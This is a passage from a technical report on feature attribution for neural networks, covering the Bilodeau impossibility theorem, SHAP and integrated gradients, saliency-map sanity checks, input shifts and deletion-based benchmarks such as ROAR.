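Both functions rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A complete method's attributions add up to that rise, so it must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases.

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at the input | +1 | −1 |
| Output after raising the input to 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Output after lowering the input to 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
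| Output after resetting the input to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution correctly gives the effect of resetting the input to 0, but it gives no information about small moves. Any attribution A is compatible with any slope s at the input, because a function with slope 2A − s from 0 to 0.5 and slope s from 0.5 to 1 rises by A in total.

More simply, a contribution's sign can give the wrong direction even in a linear model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) measures contributions from the average input, so the contribution of a feature with slope α is α times the difference you get from its value minus its average. If the slope is 2, the average is 10 and the value is 4, the contribution is −12, yet raising the feature raises the output. Dividing the contribution by the difference, −12 by −6, recovers the slope of 2. This correction fails for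 g, where it gives 1 but the true slope is −1.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim published in the journal PNAS in January 2024, turns this kind of example into a general result. Suppose someone sees only a model's attributions at an input and has to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way nearby, for example whether raising a feature slightly raises the output. The true positive rate is the probability of a "yes" when the model does behave that way, and the true negative rate is the probability of a "no" when it doesn't. Both are worst-case rates, so the rule has to work for every model in the class. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "yes" with probability p gets rates of p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem says that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

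true positive rate + true negative rate ≤ 1.

"Complete" here means that the contributions add up to the output minus its average over a distribution of baseline inputs. A single baseline is a special case. For the proof, "linear" need only mean that, if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the contribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used family of methods built on the Shapley method, meet both conditions.

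The linearity axiom, which integrated gradients satisfies, would not be enough on its own. A method could add the first feature's slope to that feature's contribution and subtract the same amount from the second feature's contribution. The total would stay the same and the method would still satisfy the axiom, but one could work out the slope from the scores.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Bilodeau and colleagues call such a class moderately rich and say that neural networks easily qualify. For instance, a ReLU network can compute g for t ≥ 0 as 3t − 4 ReLU(t − 0.5). Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood of the input, because that is where the proof changes the model.

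The proof uses models that add up one function per feature. For these models, completeness and linearity require each feature's contribution to equal its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. Suppose two models behave differently near the input, such as one rising and the other falling. Each function can be changed outside that neighbourhood to adjust its average over the baseline until both models give the feature the same contribution, as the steep first half of g does. The two models then have identical attributions, so any rule that uses only attributions returns "yes" for both with the same probability p. Its true positive rate is therefore at most p, and its true negative rate is at most 1 − p.

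Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse and to finding features that a model should not rely on, as well as to the direction of small changes.

### What the gradient can settle

A gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. For sufficiently small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient does settle the question. At the input 1, it is +1 for f and −1 for g, which correctly separates them. (If the gradient is zero, the direction can remain open: t³ and −t³ both have slope 0 at t = 0, but one rises there and the other falls.)

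What counts as "sufficiently small" depends on the model, because the proof sets its limit for one model at a time. Suppose g peaked at an input of 0.99 instead of 0.5, but still had a value of 0 at the baseline and a value of 1 and slope of −1 at the input. The gradient would predict that lowering the input to 0.8 raises the output to 1.2, but the output would fall to about 0.82. The gradient can therefore fail as badly as an attribution if someone fixes the size of the change in advance and knows nothing else about the network.

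Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different criterion in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this criterion, gradients are not informative about differentiable functions in general. This is consistent with the gradient's guarantee for small changes, because knowing the exact slope at one point rules out almost nothing about how the function behaves a short distance away.

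Both quantities are more useful when there is a limit on how sharply the function bends. Let L again be that limit, the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. For integrated gradients, dividing a feature's contribution by the feature's distance from its baseline value gives its average slope along the straight line. That average differs from the slope at the input by at most ½L times the length of the line. If the average is larger in magnitude than this bound, the slope at the input has the same sign. The check is weak for a distant baseline and, as with first-order estimates, nobody knows L for a large network.

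The sign is also informative if a model's designer has ensured that the output only ever rises, or only ever falls, with a certain feature. If the feature is above its baseline value, a positive integrated gradient means that the output rises with the feature. Raising the feature further will then not lower the output, though it may have no effect if the output has saturated.

### How often the sign is wrong

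The theorem is worst-case, so it doesn't show how often an attribution will mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that even for simple polynomial models, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. However, their proof sets the baseline's mean to zero without stating this as a condition, and the error rate depends heavily on the baseline.

How often the attribution and the slope differ in sign depends on the baseline, so a quarter is not a general error rate, even for polynomials. For example, f(t) = at + bt² has slope a + 2b at t = 1, and its attribution from a baseline of −1 is 2a. If a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution around zero, the two signs differ for 35% of such functions. From a baseline of 0.9, they differ for only 0.7%, because the attribution is then almost exactly the slope times the short distance from the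 baseline.

Networks trained in practice are neither random polynomials nor built to defeat an attribution method, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods helped with recourse and with detecting spurious features. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every case. Gradients did better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images.

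These results weaken the objection that failures occur only in contrived models. They also roughly match the theory, which suggests that the gradient helps only when the tested changes are small enough for the network. The gradient's poor results on images may mean that the changes there were too large, though a network's response to changes in many pixels at once can also be hard to predict for other reasons. Ten networks per dataset is a modest sample, and the "near chance" result applies only to these two tasks. An engineer who uses an attribution map to find a bug, and then confirms the bug by other means, does not need the map to predict the effect of a change.

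### Running the network instead

Bilodeau and colleagues propose instead to define the end task precisely and then evaluate the model repeatedly on changed inputs. This is simple for a single change. Running g at 1 and at 1.2 shows that the output falls, and no theorem about attributions rules this out.

A question that covers many possible changes can take more evaluations to answer. Ten pixels with five brightness levels each have almost 9.8 million combinations. But a program can test a random sample of changes and estimate the share that raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues give a ten-pixel example in which direct querying takes about 20,000 evaluations. That is in line with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound by which about 18,400 random draws are enough to estimate a share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many pixels vary.

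Integrated gradients needs far fewer evaluations than random sampling and returns a score for every pixel. Twenty thousand runs take little compute for a small credit model but a lot for a large language model, and a new question may need new runs. Random sampling also misses rare effects. If one change in 100,000 lowers the output, there is an 82% chance that 20,000 draws will include no such change. Adversarial patterns are rare in this sense, and a gradient is much better for finding them.

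Another response is to design attributions whose signs do give correct advice, but these must sometimes jump. Suppose an applicant's score is t², the threshold for approval is 0.81, and the applicant can move t by at most 1 either way. At t = 0.3, only moving up leads to approval, and at t = −0.3, only moving down does. Between −0.1 and 0.1, both directions work. An attribution that always points in a working direction must be positive at 0.3, negative at −0.3 and never zero in between, so it must jump somewhere. Two nearly identical applicants would get opposite advice there. Both would be advised correctly, but many people would object to an explanation that changes so abruptly.

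### Attributions as causal effects

An attribution can still be about cause and effect. Janzing and colleagues treat a model's inputs as causes of its output in the narrow sense that someone can set an input's value and rerun the model. They distinguish this from causation in the outside world, where the quantity the model predicts may itself cause the features.

SHAP averages the network's output over possible values of the features it has not yet fixed, and there are two ways to choose those values. Conditional averaging uses only values that tend to occur together with those of the fixed features. Marginal averaging ignores the fixed features and samples from the whole dataset.

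Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. The average output is 0.5 and the output at (1, 1) is 1, so the two attributions there sum to 0.5. With conditional averaging, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so each feature gets 0.25. With marginal averaging, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0.

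Changing x₂ never changes this model's output, so Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is right. Their argument implies that the SHAP software was better than SHAP's definition, because Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones.

Janzing and colleagues support the argument with experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements of human movement. Marginal averaging gave contributions closer to the correct ones than conditional averaging did. But they define the correct contribution as slope times distance from the average, which already excludes credit for a correlated feature that the model ignores. The experiments therefore show that conditional averaging departs from this definition, but they give no independent reason to adopt the definition. Someone who wants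 to know what x₂ reveals about the output could reasonably prefer conditional averages. Another drawback of marginal averaging is that it runs the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

With marginal averaging, each switch in the Shapley method is an intervention, so the contribution is an average causal effect. But each switch ends at the feature's present value, and an applicant needs to know the effect of changing the feature from that value. For example, switching t from 0 to 1 has the same effect in f and g, but raising t above 1 has opposite effects in the two.

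With several features, a contribution may not match the effect of resetting its feature either. The small network F outputs x + y, capped at 2. At (2, 1), with a zero baseline, the integrated-gradient contributions are 4/3 for x and 2/3 for y. Resetting x alone to zero lowers the output by 1, and resetting y alone doesn't change it. The Shapley contributions, 3/2 for x and 1/2 for y, don't match these effects either.

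Neither attributions nor gradients account for how features affect one another in the world, which matters for recourse. Changing the income input in a lender's program leaves every other input the same, but a person who actually earns more may also save more or move house. Predicting that person's new score then requires a model of those effects.

### What the theorem leaves standing

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that nobody defined contributions as predictions of how the output would change. Sarpong and Commey describe a feature attribution as distributing credit or blame for a prediction, and the theorem doesn't show that SHAP or integrated gradients does this incorrectly.

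However, this defence gives up the inference from a feature's contribution to how the output would change. Someone who tells an applicant to raise a feature because its contribution was positive is predicting the effect of raising it, and needs evidence for that prediction. So does an engineer who plans to alter a network's behaviour by amplifying the internal features with the largest contributions.

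### A test on features inside a language model

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether attributions to internal features predict how the output would change. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a large learned set. Theirs covers layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and has 32,768 features.

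They trained two probes, or simple classifiers, to read from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. One probe is linear and the other is a small neural network. They computed attributions for each probe's output and then steered GPT-2 along 116 features, one at a time. The measured effect was the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". These are the rank correlations between scores and effects when they steered only at the last position in the sentence:

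| Score for each feature | Probe | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP and integrated gradients (identical here) | Linear | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Probe weight | Linear | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | Small network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | Small network | 0.28 | −0.05 |

The attributions correlated moderately with the size of the steering effects but not with their direction. The linear probe's weights, which are its gradient and so measure sensitivity, correlated with direction but not size. This would fit everything above, but the details of the experiment are reasons for caution.

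For the linear probe, a feature's averaged attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activation over 2,000 test sentences and its mean over 100 baseline sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. Multiplying the weights by such signs would remove most of their correlation with the direction of the output change, even if attribution were a sound method. The size of the attribution is still informative, because it reflects the size of the weight and how much the feature varies.

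Attributions for single sentences are a fairer test. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with the effects of switching features off in 100 sentences and found correlations of 0.09 to 0.14 with the direction of the effects. These correlations are positive but too weak to use for choosing which way to steer.

The attributions explain the probe, while the effects come from GPT-2's own logits. A feature can help a probe recognise positive reviews without influencing what GPT-2 writes next, so some of the mismatch may have causes other than the attribution methods. The study also covers only one model, layer and task. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the steering test on ten random samples of 20 features, none of the associations remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests across all the samples.

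They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen ones fairly well, with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler cause may also be that a feature the deletion switches off ends up near its baseline value, so it contributes little to the output for the edited sentence.

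For the small-network probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them did with the measured effects. Methods that divide the same output by similar rules can agree for that reason alone, so their agreement doesn't show that they predict those effects, though it is sometimes offered as reassurance. Such agreement also isn't typical. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

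### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with each model's attributions, stable if it is the same for every retrained model, and complete if it has no ties. This is a different result from the theorem above, though readers could easily mistake it for a stronger version.

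The proof takes four lines. If one training run gives a model that attributes more to income than to debt, and another run gives a model that does the opposite, a single fixed ranking without ties must disagree with one of them. This is correct but follows almost directly from the definitions. The proof takes the attributions as the standard of faithfulness, so it can't show whether they predict the effect of a change. The importance scores it ranks are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

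Caraker and colleagues had a proof checker verify 305 theorems. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but some of the assumptions fit real models poorly. For gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees in sequence, they derive a formula for how much more importance one of two correlated features should get. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives a ratio of 5.26, but they measured 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. They propose a corrected formula for the gap, but it does not fit every depth. They also write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although integrated gradients has both properties.

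The practical warning is more reliable than the formula. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and report that rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of them. The work is a preprint by independent researchers, so the figure needs confirmation, but anyone can check their own case by retraining a model a few times.

If two features are always equal in the data, a model that outputs x₁ and a model that outputs x₂ make the same predictions on every example. Raising x₁ alone changes only the first model's output, and both the gradients and the marginal attributions show this correctly. Attributions vary between retrained models because the training data can't determine which of the two models to learn. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over many retrained models, which would give the two features equal credit here. The average reasonably summarizes what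 training tends to produce, but it is wrong about the effect of raising either feature in either model.

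## How pixel-level maps fare when they are tested

Because nobody knows the correct map for a large network, most tests check whether a map has a property that any correct map must have, such as changing when the network changes. A map that fails is suspect, but passing proves little because a wrong map can pass too.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

An edge detector is a program that marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture, without using a neural network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows that the maps some popular methods produce look very similar to an edge detector's output. A map that traces the outline of a bird may therefore contain no information about the network that recognised the bird.

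The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the logits and working down to the input. The weights store what the network has learned, so a map meant to help with debugging should change when they are randomized. The paper applies this test in 17 steps to Inception v3, a classifier of photographs, and repeats it on small networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. One of its measures is rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

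In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it gets more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network can only do this by memorising them, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the map of a scan is the same whether the network was trained on the real diagnoses or the random ones, it can't have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

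| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Object stays visible, but signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |

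Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed under random weights either. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and that the two guided methods fail.

On Inception v3, however, Grad-CAM's scores on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, stayed high and clustered with those of the two guided methods. The judgement that Grad-CAM passes therefore depends on the other measures and on how its maps look.

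### Why the object survives

Integrated gradients and gradient times input both multiply a slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and randomising the weights changes only the slope. So with a black baseline, a digit's black background stays blank and the digit stands out, even when the weights are random.

The rank correlation between two maps can depend heavily on whether we keep the signs of their values. Suppose a fifth of an image's pixels are white and the rest are black, the baseline is black, and we make two maps by multiplying the image by two unrelated sets of random slopes. If we take absolute values, every white pixel ranks above every black one in both maps, and the rank correlation is 0.98. If we keep the signs, a different half of the white pixels ranks below the black ones in each map, and the correlation is 0.

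In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier. On an Inception network, the map without the multiplier looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the map with it still showed the object. The map without it also had an SSIM score about half as high. But rank correlation was near zero for both maps once the last layer was randomised, so whether the multiplier looks like a problem depends on the measure.

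Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested BERT, a language model, on classifying film reviews, and its maps changed both with and without the multiplier. A word's score is the sum of the contributions from all the numbers in its embedding. Positive and negative contributions largely cancel, and no outline of the input remains. They recommend looking at both versions of the map. Comparing them helps show where the visible shape comes from, but the version without the multiplier is an average slope, and its values don't add up to a difference in output.

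It is also debatable whether the visible digit is an error. If black is the baseline, black pixels contribute nothing in either a random or a trained network, so the map is correct in both cases. The information about the network is in the signs and relative sizes of the white pixels' scores, and displaying absolute values hides the signs. The visible digit is not evidence that the network recognised it.

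Adebayo and colleagues found a reason why even the plain gradient of a convolutional network can show edges. They analysed a network that applies a single three-by-three filter across the whole image, followed by ReLUs and a sum. In an evenly coloured area, the same pattern of ReLUs is active around every pixel, so the derivatives are all equal. At an edge, the pattern differs and so do the derivatives, even when the weights are random.

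A method can also pass because its designers built it to. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute gradient times input for every label. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen label only if that score is positive and the highest of all the labels' scores, or negative and the lowest. With 1,000 labels and random slopes, about two pixels in a thousand keep their scores, so the map is almost blank when the weights are random. But this does not show that the method keeps the right pixels in a trained network. It drops a pixel that raised the chosen logit by 3 if that pixel raised another logit by 4.

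### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the results. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network should respond to it, and an untrained one may too. Similar maps from the two networks would then both be reasonable.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to rely on other parts of the image. In one, the network classifies digits by whether their bottom half is missing. In another, each picture combines two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. On these tasks, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon picture, the trained network's maps marked only the relevant photograph.

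This conflicts with the BlockMNIST results, where Shah and colleagues found that gradient saliency maps of ordinary networks also marked the irrelevant block. Yona and Greenfeld give example pictures but no similarity scores, so their results show that Guided Backpropagation *can* depend on the trained weights, but not how often it marks the right object. They think the randomisation test may be too weak to tell most methods apart, even when done carefully.

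The distribution of the random weights seems to matter little, since Adebayo and colleagues obtained identical results with two different ones. The similarity measure and the order of the layers matter more. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy maps score better when similarity is measured with SSIM. The SSIM formula contains the covariance between two patches, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. A map of fresh random numbers would therefore get a nearly perfect score for changing with the network. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so this may explain part of their good result.

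Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can. Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons have random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as strong as the other's. If the strong group makes a positive contribution to the next neuron, the chance that the weak group makes a larger one is only about 3%. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in ResNet-34, a residual network, and found that the 1,000 logits still correlated with their original values. An accurate map should therefore stay partly the same, and a noisy map would score better even though it is less accurate.

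Binder and colleagues accept that a map should depend on the weights. They object to ranking methods by how much their maps change, and would use the test only to check whether the maps change at all. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* likewise describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Several of the critics invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which also scores badly on the test. This gives them a stake in the argument, but anyone can check the point about noise.

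*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it with its randomised counterpart. The similarity scores of gradient methods rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation barely changed. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another, so noise that averaging can remove explains about a tenth of the gap.

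They also propose a test that needs no similarity measure. It randomises the whole network and measures the increase in the map's complexity, defined as the entropy of its scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient on this test, but in some settings maps of pure noise ranked above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. A noise map is equally complex before and after randomisation, so it scores about zero, while a map that changes completely but becomes simpler gets a negative score. Neither this ranking nor the one it replaces therefore settles which methods are better.

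The maps from every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree, so all the methods pass by the yes-or-no standard. Apart from these scores, there is still reason to distrust Guided Backpropagation, because it can return (1, 1) where small changes to the input don't affect the output at all, as it did for the small network with the flat top.

### Shifting every input

Software for images may encode black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. The encoding is a convention, and a network can compensate for it exactly. If every input moves by m, replacing the first layer's bias b with b − w·m gives

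w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b,

so every later activation stays the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, argue that the two networks should get the same map for the same picture. They call this requirement input invariance. It isn't the same as implementation invariance, because the two networks give different outputs if they receive the same numbers.

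One pixel and a linear model are enough to show the problem. Let the first model be 2x. On a scale that is lower by 1, the second must be 2x + 2. For a white pixel:

| | First model, white = 1 | Second model, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 | 2 |

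Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both encodings, but gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did not. Integrated gradients did give identical maps with a black baseline, because the researchers set that baseline to the darkest value in the shifted data, so it moved with the images.

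They then shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern, again adjusting the bias to compensate. A uniform image of the darkest value no longer corresponded to the old black image, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps from every baseline they tried. They also chose a shift that made gradient times input produce a hand-drawn cat. For an image x with gradient g and any picture s, a shift of m = s/g − x at each pixel where g isn't zero makes gradient times input equal to s there.

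These examples show a serious risk in using zero as a baseline without checking what zero encodes. They are weaker evidence against integrated gradients itself, because the failure comes from choosing the baseline by a rule that does not shift with the data. In the second model, zero means white, so a contribution of 0 for a white pixel correctly measures its difference from white. Shifting the baseline by the same m as the data leaves x − x′ and all the gradients along the line unchanged. This also holds for the checkerboard.

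Guided Backpropagation passes this test because its backward pass depends only on the weights and on which neurons are active, and the shift changes neither. But its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues destroyed what the network had learned, a failure that the shift test alone doesn't detect.

### Deleting the highest-ranked pixels

A more direct test is to replace the pixels that a map ranks highest. If they matter most, the network's score should fall faster than when randomly chosen pixels are replaced. Binder and colleagues ran this test on three networks with 1,000 photographs, replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions of each photograph, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

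However, deletion is a large change, so it favours scores meant to describe large changes. For the model 2a + 0.1b in the first section, the gradient ranks a first, but deleting b lowers the output much more. The gradient would therefore do badly in this test, even though it is correct about small changes.

The altered images are also unlike anything in the training data, so a score may fall because the network was not trained on grey squares, and not because the squares cover informative pixels. Hooker and colleagues propose a remedy called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They delete the top-ranked pixels from the images, train new networks on the result, and measure how much accuracy drops. Grey squares are then part of the training data. On artificial data, accuracy after retraining held steady until 75% of the inputs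 were gone, when the deletions reached the informative ones.

Retraining takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion, with three runs each, for a total of 120 training runs. It used CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too long. Integrated gradients did poorly even though it satisfies completeness, which fixes only the total of the scores. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), also on CIFAR-10, removing pixels selected by integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Removing pixels selected by Grad-CAM lowered accuracy more.

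A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the deleted pixels carried information that the new networks couldn't find elsewhere. A small drop is harder to interpret, because the remaining pixels may carry the same information as the deleted ones. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map ranks the first pixel highest, but after its deletion a new network learns to use the second, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues note that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes more broadly that ROAR mainly measures whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. Shah and colleagues' retraining test has the same limitation.

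ROAR also seems to give blurry maps higher scores. Smoothing the maps from the 2021 paper's own method raised their score to about the level of Grad-CAM's. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD, a variant that fills the gaps with more natural values. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar. If a sharp map marks every second pixel of an object, the pixels left after removal still show what it is, but a blurry map marks a solid patch, so no pixels are left in between. Even a solid patch can leave information behind, though. If a map marks a digit perfectly and the experimenter paints those pixels grey, a new network can learn to recognise the digit from the shape of the grey area.

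In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the choice of replacement for deleted patches matters, without retraining the network. Their classifier labels breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It is a transformer, a network that divides each image into patches and computes how strongly each patch draws on the others. They deleted patches in the order given by each map and averaged the network's confidence throughout, so a lower average indicates a better map. The black and white replacements were both outside the range of intensities in the test scans. Attention masking stops the network from using a patch, without replacing it.

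| Order of deletion | Black | White | Scan's lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat random deletion by only 0.009, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random deletion by 0.176. Random deletion with black patches gives an average confidence of 0.355, barely above the one third that a three-class network would give by guessing. Black patches apparently ruin the prediction wherever they are placed, so the map has almost no influence on the result.

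Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement, but the evidence for this is weaker because the uncertainty intervals of the two leading methods overlap in every column. The comparison also depends on whether a map is specific to one class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes raised its score under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. The test set had only 116 scans and the classifier was right on 57% of them, so the exact values may not apply to other networks. But the problem with black patches could arise wherever the replacement is very different from the network's training data.

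### When maps disagree

Guided Backpropagation did worst in one of these tests and beat the gradient in another. Different methods also produce different maps. Kindermans and colleagues call the methods surprisingly divergent, which fits the low rank correlations in the comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite.

Some disagreement is inevitable, because the methods compute different things. For the small network with the flat top at (2, 1), the gradient gives (0, 0), integrated gradients (4/3, 2/3), the Shapley method (3/2, 1/2) and Guided Backpropagation (1, 1). The first three are correct answers to different questions. A user who expects one true map would see four contradictory explanations and might choose the one that looks most plausible, which favours whatever the user already believed. It is better to decide first whether the question is about a small change or a comparison with a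 baseline, because that rules out most of the methods before anyone sees a map.

Deletion scores don't always distinguish between different maps either. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout both scored 0.336 in the breast MRI study, yet their maps of scans without a lesion looked noticeably different. Two methods can rank patches differently and still get the same average score, particularly if several parts of the image contain the same information.

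### Cues that nobody suspects

Many people use maps to find out whether a network relies on something it shouldn't. This is easiest if they already know what to look for. In Yona and Greenfeld's espresso task, the designers knew which photograph mattered and could see that the map marked it. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a printed label in X-rays can check whether the map highlights the label, then remove the label and run the network again.

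An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular cue has to recognise it from the map. Poolpol and colleagues point out that a heatmap may cover a lesion because of the structure of the image, even if the network used something else. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with such searches, every method performed near chance on images.

Some cues, such as overall brightness, have no location. Suppose that scans from one hospital are brighter and its patients are sicker, and that a network's score is ten times the average brightness of a scan's 50,176 pixels. The derivative is 0.0002 at every pixel, so the gradient saliency map is uniformly grey. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel 0.0002 times its brightness, so the map, once rescaled for display, is an exact copy of the scan. If the scan shows a lesion, the map does too, and a doctor could easily conclude that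 the network had found it. Both maps are correct, but neither would lead most people to suspect that the score depends on average brightness.

### What remains when the method is right

An analyst can avoid several of the failures above and still use pixel-level methods by using the true gradient instead of Guided Backpropagation, keeping the signs, moving the baseline with the data, and masking patches with something other than black. The brightness example is different because the calculation is correct, and the problem is describing the network pixel by pixel.

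People usually want to know how a network responds to features such as brightness, stripes or a type of tissue, but a pixel-level map scores individual pixels. The pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show a stripe in one photograph and grass in the next. The derivative with respect to that pixel gives the effect of a small change in its brightness, whereas a stripe is a pattern across many pixels. If a map marks the flank of a zebra, the network may be responding to the stripes, the strong contrast or the animal's outline, and the map doesn't show which.

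A pixel-level map covers one image, and averaging maps over many images can cancel the pattern those images have in common. The first network in this report is an example. Its logit is 4h₁ + 5h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so it responds to contrast between two neighbouring pixels, whichever is lighter. The gradient is (4, −4) at (3, 1) and (−5, 5) at (1, 3). Each is correct for its own image, but their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the network look almost insensitive to both pixels. Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation but shows only that both pixels matter, which would also be true of a network that responds to brightness.

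Users also can't test a hypothesis directly with a map. To find out whether a network uses contrast, they have to look at heatmaps and judge whether they seem consistent with that idea. A directional derivative could test the idea directly if one direction meant "more contrast", but no single direction in pixel space does, since (1, −1) increases the contrast at (3, 1) and reduces it at (1, 3).

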